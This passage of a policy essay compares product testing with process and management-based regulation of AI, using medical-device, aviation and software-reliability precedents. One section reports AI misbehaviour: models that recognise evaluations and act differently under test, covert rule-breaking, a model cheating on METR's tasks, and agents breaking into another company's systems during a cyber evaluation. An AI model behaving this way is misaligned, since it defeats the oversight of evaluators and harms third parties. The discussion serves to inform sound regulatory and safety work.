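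The duty to validate certain processes still applies, although Section 820.75 is no longer in force. According to FDA's question-and-answer page, *Quality Management System Regulation*, the new rules took effect on 2 February 2026. They incorporate into US law ISO 13485:2016, the international standard for medical device quality management systems, whose requirements the agency considers "substantially similar" to the old ones taken as a whole. FDA's manual for inspectors, *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), lists process validation under clause 7.5.6 of the standard. That clause is slightly wider than the old section because it also covers output that a firm could verify but doesn't.

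An AI developer can't easily do the same for training. A syringe factory repeats one fixed process thousands of times, while a frontier developer trains a few large models and changes the data, scale and methods each time. By the FDA's standards, the developer would rarely have a finished process to validate. It also has no equivalent of the killing curve, because nobody has found a regular relationship between hours of safety training and the remaining chance of a dangerous answer that would hold far beyond the range testers can observe.

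Littlewood and Strigini described this limit of testing for software in general. An engineer can load a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry and then trust it under normal traffic. But software fails on particular combinations of inputs, so passing a harder test doesn't guarantee that it will pass an easier one. Some parts of AI development can still be validated. For example, a developer could validate a filter that removes documents about pathogens from its training data by planting known examples of such documents and counting how many the filter catches.

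### Uses that nobody listed

The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are like real use. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a program's reliability is always its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and engineers had no method for predicting reliability in one environment from results in another.

The triage model's environment is a hospital's patients, whom a tester can sample, but a general-purpose model's environment includes anything anyone might type in any language. Suppose a developer somehow tests a perfectly representative sample of three million prompts and finds no failures. If one prompt in 100,000 is in a particular minority language, the sample contains about 30 such prompts. The upper bound on the failure rate is then one in a million overall but about 10 per cent for speakers of that language.

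Attackers make this problem worse because they don't choose prompts at random. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon will keep rephrasing the request until one version works, and may then post it online for others to copy. A prompt that almost no ordinary user would type may become the most common one among criminals within a week. Customers can also alter the model after the test.

This is a good argument against relying on one general test before release, but regulators can test the applications built on the model, many of which are as narrow as the triage tool. They can also test the model only for a short list of severe dangers, such as help with culturing a pathogen. A test of that kind can prove that the danger exists. If the testers find nothing, they have learned only that they couldn't get the model to give dangerous help with the prompts, tools and time they had.

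A developer that must write a hazard analysis has to imagine how people will use the model, and it will miss many of the same uses as a tester. The advantage of process rules comes from duties that continue after release. A developer that has to sample real conversations, investigate complaints and update its analysis can discover uses it failed to predict. This monitoring is also a form of testing, done on real users who may already have been harmed.

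### Systems that behave differently under test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests for its diesel cars. US regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running to detect when a car was probably being tested. It switched the emissions controls fully on for the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

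A larger sample would not have helped the EPA. The cars did meet the limit in the laboratory, so even a million tests would have given a tight bound only on the failure rate in that setting.

The Volkswagen case is also awkward for supporters of process rules. US law already required carmakers to disclose software that reduced the effect of emissions controls in normal driving, and Volkswagen left this software out of its certification applications. A better product test exposed the company. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens that had passed in the laboratory exceeded the emissions limit many times over. Regulators could have found this years earlier by testing cars on the road.

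Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that behaved differently during tests, but a language model could learn to do this without anyone intending it. Training rewards whatever behaviour scores well, and test questions often look different from real ones. They tend to be tidier, and some describe implausibly convenient opportunities to misbehave. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that, given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

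In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI models for deception, found evidence that some models not only recognise tests but also behave differently because of them. They trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. In one of them, o3, the rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered the reasoning to remove that idea, covert actions became more common, so part of the improvement probably came from recognising the test. It is hard to say how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

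A model sometimes cheats on a test instead of doing the task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that ran from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not regard the figures as robust. If a law imposed extra duties on models with a time horizon above 40 hours, whether it covered this model could depend on how cheating was scored.

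METR could give a range only because it had noticed the cheating, and this is the best defense of testing. Testers can read what a model did as well as its final score. They can replay real requests so that a test looks like ordinary use, or examine the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognized a test. A regulator can also keep its questions secret and change them often. These measures help, but a tester who sees no sign of test recognition still can't tell whether the model behaved normally or the signs were too subtle to notice. Access to the training process can provide different evidence, such as whether the developer trained the model on questions that closely resembled the test.

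### Harm before release

Testing a finished product can prevent only the harm that would come after the test. But developers have to run an AI model to train and evaluate it, often with access to a web browser or a command line, and the evaluation itself can cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. A thief could also copy the model's weights months before release. Testing the model can't show whether the developer kept the weights secure, because copying them doesn't change how the model behaves.

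Drug regulation has a similar problem, since a drug can injure people during the trials meant to show whether it is safe. Regulators therefore review each trial's plan before it starts and require the researchers to watch for injuries and stop if there are too many. Equivalent rules for AI would require developers to isolate the model from the internet during risky tests, record what it does and keep someone available to shut it down.

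A developer could instead test unfinished versions of the model at intervals and give each one access to tools only after it passes. That would catch some dangers earlier, but a law that required it would be a process rule that includes product tests. Ordinary law already covers these cases, since breaking into another company's computers is unlawful whether or not a product is for sale. That may be enough for small harms, but it gives the victim a claim afterwards, which is of little use if the harm is very large or the developer can't pay.

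### Process evidence has no failure rate either

If tests can't show that a model fails less than once in a million uses, an approved development process usually can't show it either. Littlewood and Strigini put numbers on this. Suppose that a firm has used the same development method n times, and that each time the result turned out to be reliable enough. If each use has the same unknown chance of success, and the observer starts with no view about it, the chance that the next product will also be reliable enough is

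(n + 1)/(n + 2)

If all of a firm's first n products succeeded, one formula puts the chance that the next will succeed at (n+1)/(n+2). After ten successes in ten attempts, that is 11/12, or about 92 per cent. To reach 99.9 per cent, the firm would need 998 successes in a row. Littlewood and Strigini thought the formula was probably too generous, because it treats each new project as similar to the old ones and nobody had a good measure of similarity between software projects. The firm must also know that its earlier products succeeded, and if the requirement is one failure in a billion hours, it can learn that only from an enormous amount of use.

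Aviation authorities had already met this difficulty with aircraft software. Their guidance contained no numerical failure rate for software errors because no available method could estimate one with enough confidence. Instead, it gave developers good practices to follow and documents to produce. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini objected that this replaced proof that nobody could supply with proof that was insufficient. In their 2011 article they were just as critical of IEC 61508, a general safety standard that recommends stricter practices for more critical software, complaining that its users still did not agree on how reliable a system was if its makers had followed the recommended practices.

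They did think that good practice, such as careful reviews and mathematical proofs, raises the probability that a program contains no faults at all, because it removes bugs. That is different from saying that the program fails less than once in a given number of hours. The distinction is useful for a small program that shuts down a reactor, because such a program might have no faults. It is much less useful for a large language model, since no developer claims that its model never gives a bad answer.

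The numbers used to validate processes in medical device factories come from tests, such as counting surviving spores and examining finished devices. The 1997 FDA guide even allowed firms to validate a process retrospectively, using accumulated production, testing and control data on a product already on sale. Validation moves the testing from each product to the process that makes it, which works well when the process is stable and the products are alike.

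Combining development records with test results is better than using either alone. An observer can base their initial confidence on a good development record, then update it with test results. Littlewood and Strigini found that the gain from doing this was real but not dramatic, because limited testing cannot turn modest initial confidence into high confidence.

An alternative is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which assessors could never assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from a separate mechanism. A hospital could do the same with its triage model. After 3,000 representative cases without a dangerous mistake, it could assume that the model makes one such mistake in every 1,000 cases, and have a nurse check the patients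 in the waiting room without seeing their rankings.

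## When regulators should require firms to manage risk themselves

Neither tests nor development records can prove that a complex product is safe, so a regulator has to choose between imperfect instruments. Coglianese and Lazer base the choice on how hard it is for the government to get information. If getting it took no effort, any instrument would work, because the government could write an infinitely detailed design rule, tax every harm at exactly the right rate, or judge each firm's plan instantly. In practice, it should pick the instrument that relies on information it can get easily.

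### The two conditions

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the case for management-based regulation is strongest when the government can't cheaply measure the harm firms cause, and when the firms differ from one another or change quickly.

Regulators can sometimes measure outcomes indirectly. For example, they can use the amount of fuel a power station burns to calculate how much carbon dioxide it emits. They have no such shortcut for measuring how safely a plant stores chemicals. Accidents are rare, so a badly run plant can look as safe as a well-run one for years.

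Firms count as alike if they have similar operations today and their technology is stable over time. Few industries qualify. When the FDA wrote a rule for fruit juice, it noted that no two processors had the same ingredient source, technique, or facilities. The US workplace rule on hazardous chemicals covers more than 25,000 sites, from refineries to public wastewater plants.

Coglianese and Lazer combine the conditions in a four-cell grid. If harm is easy to measure and the firms are alike, a performance rule or a technology rule can work. If harm is easy to measure but the firms differ, a performance rule is the better choice. If harm is hard to measure but the firms are alike, a technology rule is better, because one good method will suit them all. For example, a regulator could require all dry cleaners with the same machine to fit the same vapour trap. If harm is hard to measure and the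 firms differ, the government can neither check the result nor prescribe the method, so Coglianese and Lazer place management-based regulation in this cell.

Coglianese and Lazer don't claim that management-based regulation is useful only in that cell, or that it always works there. Under these conditions, firms know more than the government, but they won't necessarily use that knowledge to protect the public.

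### What planning is worth to a firm

To find out when firms will do so, Coglianese and Lazer model a firm that first decides whether to plan and then whether to carry out the plan. The model has four quantities:

- Cp is the cost of planning.
- M is the firm's payoff from carrying out the plan, which can be negative. The firm learns M only by planning, so beforehand it relies on the expected value, E(M).
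- P1 is the expected penalty for not planning.
- P2 is the expected penalty for planning and then not acting on the plan.

An expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A firm with a plan carries it out if M > −P2. A firm makes a plan in the first place if E(M) − Cp > −P1. Without any penalties, four scenarios are possible:

- Scenario A: planning looks worthwhile (E(M) > Cp) and so does acting on the plan (M > 0). The government doesn't need a mandate. The EU's voluntary environmental management scheme relies on firms in this position, which cut pollution because waste costs them money.
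- Scenario B: planning looks too expensive (E(M) < Cp), but a firm that had a plan would profit from carrying it out (M > 0). The government needs to mandate only the planning. The Massachusetts toxic chemicals law does this, and in one survey about 80 per cent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.
- Scenario C: planning looks worthwhile (E(M) > Cp), but the firm discovers that the useful measures would cost it money (M < 0). The government has to mandate action.
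- Scenario D: neither planning nor acting pays (E(M) < Cp and M < 0). The government has to mandate both. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common case. They put food safety here, because it is hard to trace an illness back to a particular plant, so a careless plant often escapes the cost.

A mandate to act also changes the value of planning. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a firm thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. There is also a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it. The last row of the table assumes that planning costs $80,000, because Coglianese and Lazer don't give a figure.

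| What planning reveals | Chance | Firm's payoff if it can ignore the public measure | Firm's payoff if the regulator enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A saving | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| A measure that benefits only the public | 10% | $0 | −$2,000,000 |
| Nothing useful | 80% | $0 | $0 |
| Expected value of planning, E(M) | | $100,000 | −$100,000 |
| After planning costs of $80,000 | | $20,000 | −$180,000 |

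The firm plans voluntarily if the government doesn't enforce plans, but if it does, the firm plans only when the expected penalty for not planning is more than $180,000. If the regulator catches one in ten of the firms that fail to plan, the fine has to exceed $1.8 million. A government that enforced plans without requiring them would make matters worse, because the firm would stop planning and nobody would find the $1 million saving.

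A firm can also plan and hide what it finds. If it discovers the $2 million measure and leaves it out of the plan, it saves $2 million minus whatever it expects to pay if someone finds out. A firm that is sure it won't be caught values planning at $100,000 again, so it willingly files a plan that omits the worst hazard. Or it can pay $5,000 for a superficial plan that finds nothing. A large penalty for not planning doesn't prevent either tactic unless the regulator can recognize a bad plan. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a firm's expertise is most useful for finding hazards that outsiders can't see, which are also the easiest to hide.

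Governments can respond by punishing falsified records, protecting whistleblowers and measuring some of the data independently. They can also make it less expensive for a firm to find a hazard. If the public paid $1.5 million of the $2 million, the firm's expected loss from planning would drop from $180,000 to $30,000, and a much smaller penalty would be enough. The public would pay an average of $150,000 per firm. A cheaper option is to promise not to use a firm's own audit documents against it, as US environmental regulators generally have.

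AI developers have an incentive to test their own models less thoroughly. A developer that finds that its model can help someone culture a pathogen may have to delay the release or pay for safeguards, while one that tests less carefully may miss the problem.

### Coglianese and Crum's case for AI

Coglianese and Crum argue that AI meets both conditions. Their argument has six steps:

1. AI systems vary enormously in their uses, internal design and training data, and so do the harms they cause. Researchers at MIT keep a list of more than 1,000 risks.
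2. The systems also change quickly, as developers reconfigure them and train them on new data.
3. A fixed rule assumes a stable class of products whose problems have causes that the regulator understands. AI is not like that, so a single design standard would fit most systems badly.
4. A uniform performance test would also fail, because the harmful outputs are too numerous, too hard to define or too hard for an outsider to monitor.
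5. Developers know more about their own systems than regulators do.
6. The law should therefore make each firm plan for its own risks, keep the plan up to date and let outsiders check it.

They call this a "leash" because it gives the developer room to explore but requires a person to hold the other end. They warn that without audits, firms may "go through the motions".

Coglianese and Crum would still allow specific rules where the best practice is obvious. For example, the law could require a chatbot to provide crisis hotline details when someone asks how to harm themselves.

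They concede in a footnote that narrow systems, such as car brakes, can face performance tests, and this covers a lot of AI. The triage model has one definable job, and so do most tools that read X-rays or flag suspicious payments. One of the three harms that Coglianese and Crum describe in detail also involves a fairly narrow system. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing a dark road in Arizona. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't work out what she was, and the backup driver was allegedly watching TV on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night, but a rule that cars must reliably stop for pedestrians in the dark would have dealt with that hazard directly. The plan would have been more useful for the human failure, since testing the car wouldn't reveal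 whether the company supervises its drivers.

The variety of AI can also justify regulating its uses separately. According to a summary by the Regulatory Studies Center (2025) at George Washington University, Coglianese told a panel that this variety calls for flexible regulation and sometimes for different rules for different uses. A regulator could write performance rules for the uses where it can measure performance and require plans for the rest.

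Planning duties also suit some firms better than others. Coglianese and Crum distinguish firms with harmful goals from firms whose goals are fine but whose systems have learned the wrong ones. A hospital supplier whose triage model has learned to rank patients by something irrelevant is like the second kind of firm, because it wants to know about the problem. A social media company that earns money from keeping teenagers online may already know that its algorithm shows them disturbing videos, and having to write a plan won't by itself make the company fix the algorithm.

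Stoica (2026), in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, accepts that tests before release can't cover everything a model might do. He asks how a certifier could predict what a system will do with a tool that doesn't exist yet. But Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-founded several technology companies, wants independent assessors to watch what systems do in real use, and he wants rules about outcomes, so that anything illegal for a person is also illegal when AI does it. He thinks regulation should go no further than that. He would also give legal protection to firms that monitor their systems in good faith, report incidents and fix them quickly, which would give firms less reason to avoid looking for problems.

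Stoica's comparison with people gives less support to outcome rules than he suggests. We don't imprison people for crimes they might commit, but we do require surgeons to go to medical school before they operate, and Stoica accepts "baseline qualifications" for such work. Medical training is a process requirement, and society imposes it because punishing a bad surgeon afterwards can't undo a patient's death.

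### How different are the frontier developers?

The claim that AI firms vary is much weaker at the frontier, where developers train the most capable models. Coglianese and Lazer's examples involved thousands of sites. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) counts only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, and these firms copy one another. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with rewards to reason at length before answering. By the time Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote, nearly every other frontier company had adopted the approach. A regulator overseeing ten similar firms could learn how each works and write detailed rules.

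But rules that prescribe training methods might become outdated. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that used a threshold of 10^26 training operations to decide which models it covered. The threshold would almost certainly have missed o1-mini, a small version of o1 that was better at mathematics and coding than many much larger models. Ball and Ramakrishnan also cite estimates that the share of training computation that developers spend on post-training rose from about 1 per cent to between 10 and 20 per cent. The threshold didn't dictate how developers had to build their models, but a rule that did would probably have aged at least as badly.

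For frontier developers, Coglianese and Lazer's condition holds mainly because the technology changes quickly, not because the firms differ. A plan that a regulator approves once and files away can go out of date as fast as a rule, so requiring firms to revise their plans is as important as requiring them to write one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's reason for regulating the developer doesn't depend on variety. They would apply the law to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research. Many of the duties would cover a company's activities as a whole, because some risks, such as an employee sabotaging internal safety systems or leaking research secrets, aren't properties of any model. For now, they think regulation should mainly help the public and the government learn how large the risks are. They take no position on which duties the law should impose, so their argument supports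 process regulation in general more than any particular plan requirement.

Having few firms also makes stricter supervision affordable. Coglianese and Lazer found that regulators with many sites to oversee and little money tend to check plans only after firms have started using them. The FDA did this with fish processors, while Canada's better-funded regulator approved each plan in advance. A government that oversees ten AI developers could afford to approve their plans in advance and keep examiners in their offices.

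The variety returns among the thousands of companies that build products on frontier models. No agency could keep examiners in all of their offices.

### Can a regulator judge a plan?

Coglianese and Lazer end their article with a serious difficulty for management-based regulation. A government turns to it because it can't measure the results or prescribe the method, and for the same reasons it may not know what good management looks like.

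The early years of the meat rule support this. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress. The Department of Agriculture had reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations in 44 of them, mostly because the hazard analysis was incomplete. The 47 plants were less than 1 per cent of the total and may not have been typical. The department already had inspectors in every plant, but they could generally judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said that reviewing all the plans in their areas could take up to five more years.

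In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to separate these two judgments. "Compliance assurance" would check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and "adequacy assurance" would check whether the framework meets federal minimum standards. Private verifiers could eventually do some of the compliance work, but the government would always judge adequacy itself. ARI would also require both model tests and company inspections. Tests can show that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the developer has not responded, and inspections can show that the developer never ran the tests.

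ARI thinks the government can sustain the expertise for this, and that a shortage of capacity is more likely as the number of examinations grows. The meat inspectors had the opposite problem, with enough people to cover every plant but too little training to judge the plans. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a "dearth of technical expertise" in government. ARI would give the agency special powers over hiring and pay, like those of a national laboratory, and model the examiners on the Federal Reserve staff who permanently supervise the largest banks. Because there are so few developers, the agency might need only a few hundred good people, but it would still have to compete for them with the companies it examines.

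Inspection also works only if inspectors can find the activity they are meant to inspect. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, compares AI with nuclear weapons, which require large plants and rare materials that inspectors can find, whereas a training run on rented computers looks like weather forecasting from the outside. This is a strong objection to relying on inspections to enforce a treaty, and it applies to any developer that wants to hide. It is a weaker objection to inspecting a company known to be training models, because an inspector with legal powers can read its records and interview its staff. Koonin accepts that domestic oversight can make such companies more transparent and accountable. He doubts that formal safety tests before release would work, but calls a proposal to supervise AI companies as examiners supervise banks "genuinely thoughtful".

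The regulator could also rely on private certifiers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies, with the government's authorisation, certify developers that opt in. Coglianese and Lazer warn that private certifiers have a reason to go easy on the clients who pay them, so the regulator has to watch both the firm and its certifier. ARI's final phase would partly address this by having each developer choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government assign another.

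The wording of the duty also affects how easy it is to enforce. The Massachusetts rule asks for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways to use fewer toxic chemicals. The EPA's chemical accident rule is much more specific and lists eight things that a plant's operating procedures must cover, including emergency shutdown and equipment inspections. Firms can exploit vague wording, and two inspectors may reach opposite conclusions about the same plan, but very specific wording takes away the flexibility that justified the approach. Regulators often compromise by writing a general rule and publishing detailed, non-binding guidance, although firms may treat the guidance as binding.

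### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Coglianese and Lazer take the goal of regulation as given and ask only how best to achieve it. In their account, the government sets the goal and firms choose how to meet it. The meat rule came close to this, because plants set their own critical limits but the government set standards for *Salmonella*.

Frontier AI companies have often decided both how to manage risk and how much risk is acceptable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) reports that developers' published safety frameworks generally lacked a well-defined risk tolerance, meaning a stated level of risk above which the company would have to act. Without one, risk can keep rising as models become more capable, even while the company follows its own procedures.

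A company that sets its own risk tolerance will tend to accept too much risk, even if it calculates carefully, because it can't lose more than its assets. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and reduces the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The safeguard is worth $100 million to society. But it is worth only $20 million to a company with $20 billion in assets, which would lose $30 million by installing it. Requiring the company to write a plan therefore wouldn't be enough, and neither would requiring it to carry out the plan if it could leave the safeguard out.

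One reply is that nobody knows enough to set the number yet. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) compare broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as following a particular testing protocol. They recommend starting with principles under close supervision, then probably making the requirements more specific as regulators learn. In the meantime, the developer decides what "safe" means unless the regulator is able and willing to disagree.

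ARI would have the government set the minimum from the start, using developers' published commitments, independent research and its own examiners' findings. The regulator would update the standards on a fixed cycle and could never lower the level of protection. Developers would have meaningful input but no vote. The government is the right body to decide, since the public bears most of the risk, but the proposal leaves open what the minimum should be. ARI wants developers to express their thresholds in terms of model behaviour or test results. An examiner can check a threshold such as "the model helps a novice complete four of ten steps towards a weapon", but both the developer and the regulator would still be guessing when they converted it into a probability of disaster and decided whether that probability was acceptable.

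## Certified quality systems, software lifecycles and developers

A regulator that can't judge every firm's plan can rely on a certificate instead. Private auditors certify the management systems of whole firms, while aviation and medical device authorities look at the lifecycle a developer followed for one piece of software. Between 2017 and 2022 the FDA tested certifying software companies themselves, so that their products could skip some of the usual review. It gave that up, and now approves procedures for updating a single product.

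### The management system

Management system standards follow a cycle called plan-do-check-act. Suppose the company that makes the triage model wants to handle complaints from hospitals better. It sets a target, such as answering each complaint within five days, and decides who is responsible. It carries out the plan and measures the results. If the average is nine days, someone has to find out why. Perhaps complaints arrive in a shared mailbox that nobody is assigned to check. The company assigns someone to check it, and the cycle starts again.

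ISO 9001, the International Organization for Standardization's quality management standard for firms in any industry, applies the plan-do-check-act cycle to a whole firm. Managers must work out what customers and the law require of the product, write a quality policy and set measurable objectives. They must also assign responsibilities, train staff and control documents so that nobody works from an old version. The firm must review its designs, check its suppliers, keep defective products away from customers, audit itself and correct the causes of problems.

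Like ISO 14001, the standard does not set a required level of performance. A firm whose umbrellas break in their second storm can still be certified if its specification only requires them to survive one.

Certification usually runs as follows:

1. The firm hires a certification body, usually a private company, and proposes a scope, such as particular sites, products or departments. A national accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent.
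2. An auditor reads the firm's documents, including its policies, its risk assessment and the results of its internal audits, and decides whether the firm is ready for a visit.
3. Auditors visit the firm, interview staff and compare a sample of records with the procedures. If the firm has left out something essential, such as internal audits, it has to put that right before it can get a certificate. For smaller gaps, a plan to correct them is enough.
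4. Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate, which lasts three years.
5. Auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit of part of the system.
6. Before the three years are up, they audit the whole system again.

Auditors, like the inspector of beef patties, are limited by sampling. If the triage company's procedure requires two engineers to approve every release, an auditor might ask to see the approvals for ten releases. If the company skipped the approval for 5 per cent of its releases, there is a 60 per cent chance that all ten will have been approved properly. Auditors are much better at finding a procedure that nobody follows than one that people sometimes skip.

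### ISO/IEC 42001

In December 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, which adapts this structure to AI. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2026 that the standard requires companies to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. A company must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, which a firm worried only about its own losses might not do.

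Nexurion's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, an online guide, counts 38 controls under nine objectives in the standard's annex. The objectives cover matters such as data, the AI system's lifecycle, information for users and relations with suppliers. One control requires a company to have a documented process for recording where its data came from, and another requires it to define how it will verify and validate its systems. The company itself decides which results are good enough, and may leave out controls it considers irrelevant if it gives reasons.

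Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, according to CEPA. A certificate may cover only some of a company's products. The one AWS announced in November 2024 covered four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. A surveillance audit a year later produced no findings. Microsoft lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat as covered, and the security vendor Bright Defense adds Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot in a blog post, *ISO 42001 Drives Shift to Formal AI Governance*. IBM's certificate covers only its Granite models, according to Explore Agentic's glossary entry *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*. Oracle was certified more recently. Menhinick and Faini (2026) announced the certification, which covers Oracle's AI services portfolio, in *Advancing Responsible AI for Enterprise Customers*.

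An audit's scope matters a great deal for AI because many firms build on other firms' models. AWS customers, for example, use models from several outside developers through Bedrock. An audit of Bedrock covers how AWS runs the service, so customers learn very little from it about how those developers trained their models.

Nexurion also points out that the certificate covers the management system, not a model or product. An auditor can confirm that the triage company tested a new version, that the right manager signed the results and that someone followed up on the failures. But the auditor doesn't rerun the test on other patients or decide whether the pass mark is high enough, and has no reason to look at work outside the certificate's scope. For a frontier developer, that work may include experiments on unreleased models, which can cause harm of their own.

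Auditors are new to AI management systems. ISO and IEC published their standard for the bodies that audit these systems, ISO/IEC 42006, only in 2025, and the UK's accreditation service accredited its first such body, the British Standards Institution, in January 2026. An online handbook, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), says that auditors who know both AI and management systems are scarce. It also mentions extraordinary audits after an AI incident or a change of scope. These could matter more than the yearly audits for a company that releases a new model every few months.

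CEPA thinks the certificate is useful mainly for reassuring corporate customers that an outsider has looked at how the company manages AI. The certificate has no automatic effect under the EU AI Act, which will rely on a separate quality management standard, EN 18286. CEPA expects small vendors to struggle with the cost of meeting both standards.

### Aircraft software

Lifecycle standards are much more detailed than management system standards because they specify what a developer must show about a particular program. The main one for aircraft is DO-178C, which the US non-profit RTCA published in 2011. Aviation authorities approve the aircraft or equipment that contains the software, rather than certifying the software separately, and they accept DO-178C as a way to show that the software is good enough for that approval.

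Engineers first assess what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed. This determines the software's level, which in turn determines how many objectives the developer must meet, such as showing that the detailed requirements are consistent with the general ones. The counts below come from Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing such software.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
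|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition in a decision changes the outcome on its own |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each decision goes both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Each statement runs |
| D | Minor | 26 | No minimum, but tests must check the requirements |
| E | None | 0 | No tests |

The developer must meet some objectives "with independence", meaning that someone other than the person who produced an item must verify it (Ansys, *What is DO-178C*).

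Much of the work is keeping records that link each requirement to its lines of code and its tests. According to Electronic Design's *DO-178C Enhances Safety-Critical Avionics Software Development*, an engineer must be able to follow these links in both directions. Suppose an alarm must sound if the wheels are up, the altitude is below 500 feet and the flaps are set for landing. Engineers break this requirement down into more detailed ones, and programmers write code for each. Testers write their tests from the requirements, so that a programmer's misunderstanding isn't repeated in the test.

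By tracing requirements down to code and code back up to requirements, engineers can find requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement calls for, such as a forgotten debugging function. If Volkswagen's engineers had worked this way with honest reviewers, their test-detecting code would have either needed a written requirement to detect tests or stood out for lacking one.

After testing, the developer checks which parts of the code the tests ran. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes how testers add tests for code that the first set missed. How strict this analysis must be depends on the level. For the alarm, one test in which all three conditions are true runs every statement, which satisfies level C. Level B also requires a test in which the alarm stays silent.

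If the programmer writes "or" where the requirement has "and", the alarm still sounds when all three conditions are true and stays silent when all three are false, so both tests pass. At level A the developer has to show that each condition changes the result on its own, which takes four tests: one with all three conditions true, and three with a single condition false. Any of the last three exposes the error. Good testers would probably write these tests even if level A didn't require them.

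Test coverage can't reveal a missing or mistaken requirement. If nobody considered what an altitude alarm should do when its sensor fails, the developer can trace and test every line and still ship a dangerous program. The flight control software of the Boeing 737 MAX is a well-known case of code that followed inadequate requirements.

### Medical software

IEC 62304, the equivalent standard for medical software, has three safety classes. Software belongs in class A if its failure can't lead to injury, class B if it can lead to non-serious injury, and class C if it can lead to death or serious injury. In every class, a developer must write requirements, test the software and manage changes. Class B also requires the developer to document the architecture and test how the parts work together, and class C adds a detailed design for each unit.

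The triage model would start in class C, because a patient could die in the waiting room. Since a 2015 amendment, however, developers may take account of safeguards outside the software when they choose the class. A nurse who independently checks the waiting room could justify a lower class and less paperwork. That is sensible if the nurse does check, but the people who wrote the standard could not know whether the emergency room would be too busy for that.

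### Tracing a requirement into a neural network

These methods work because somebody wrote each line of code for a purpose. Suppose the triage model is required to rank a patient with a tearing aorta as urgent. In an ordinary program, a reviewer could find the lines that deal with chest pain and blood pressure and check them against this requirement. A neural network computes the ranking by combining the patient's data with a very large number of parameters, which training adjusted all together to reduce the average error over all patients. No parameter is there specifically to meet the aorta requirement, and retraining the model to do better on aortas may make it slightly worse on strokes.

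Tracing upwards also fails, because the developer can't say which requirement a given parameter serves. The reviewer therefore can't find the equivalent of a forgotten debugging function, such as a tendency to favour patients whose records are in one hospital's format. Coverage becomes almost meaningless, because the program that runs a neural network is short and does nearly the same calculations for every input, so testing it on a single patient can run practically every statement. Researchers have proposed counting how many of the network's artificial neurons a set of tests activates, but those neurons don't correspond to requirements either.

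A developer can still trace requirements to data and tests. It could record that the aorta requirement led it to include 500 confirmed cases in the training data and 200 others in the test set, and that the model ranked all 200 correctly. By the 3/n rule, this shows with 95 per cent confidence that the model misses fewer than 1.5 per cent of similar patients. The trace is only well-organised product testing, because a reviewer cannot read the network's logic as they could with aircraft software. The ordinary code around the model, which collects the data and displays the ranking, can go through IEC 62304 in the usual way.

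### Do more objectives mean fewer failures?

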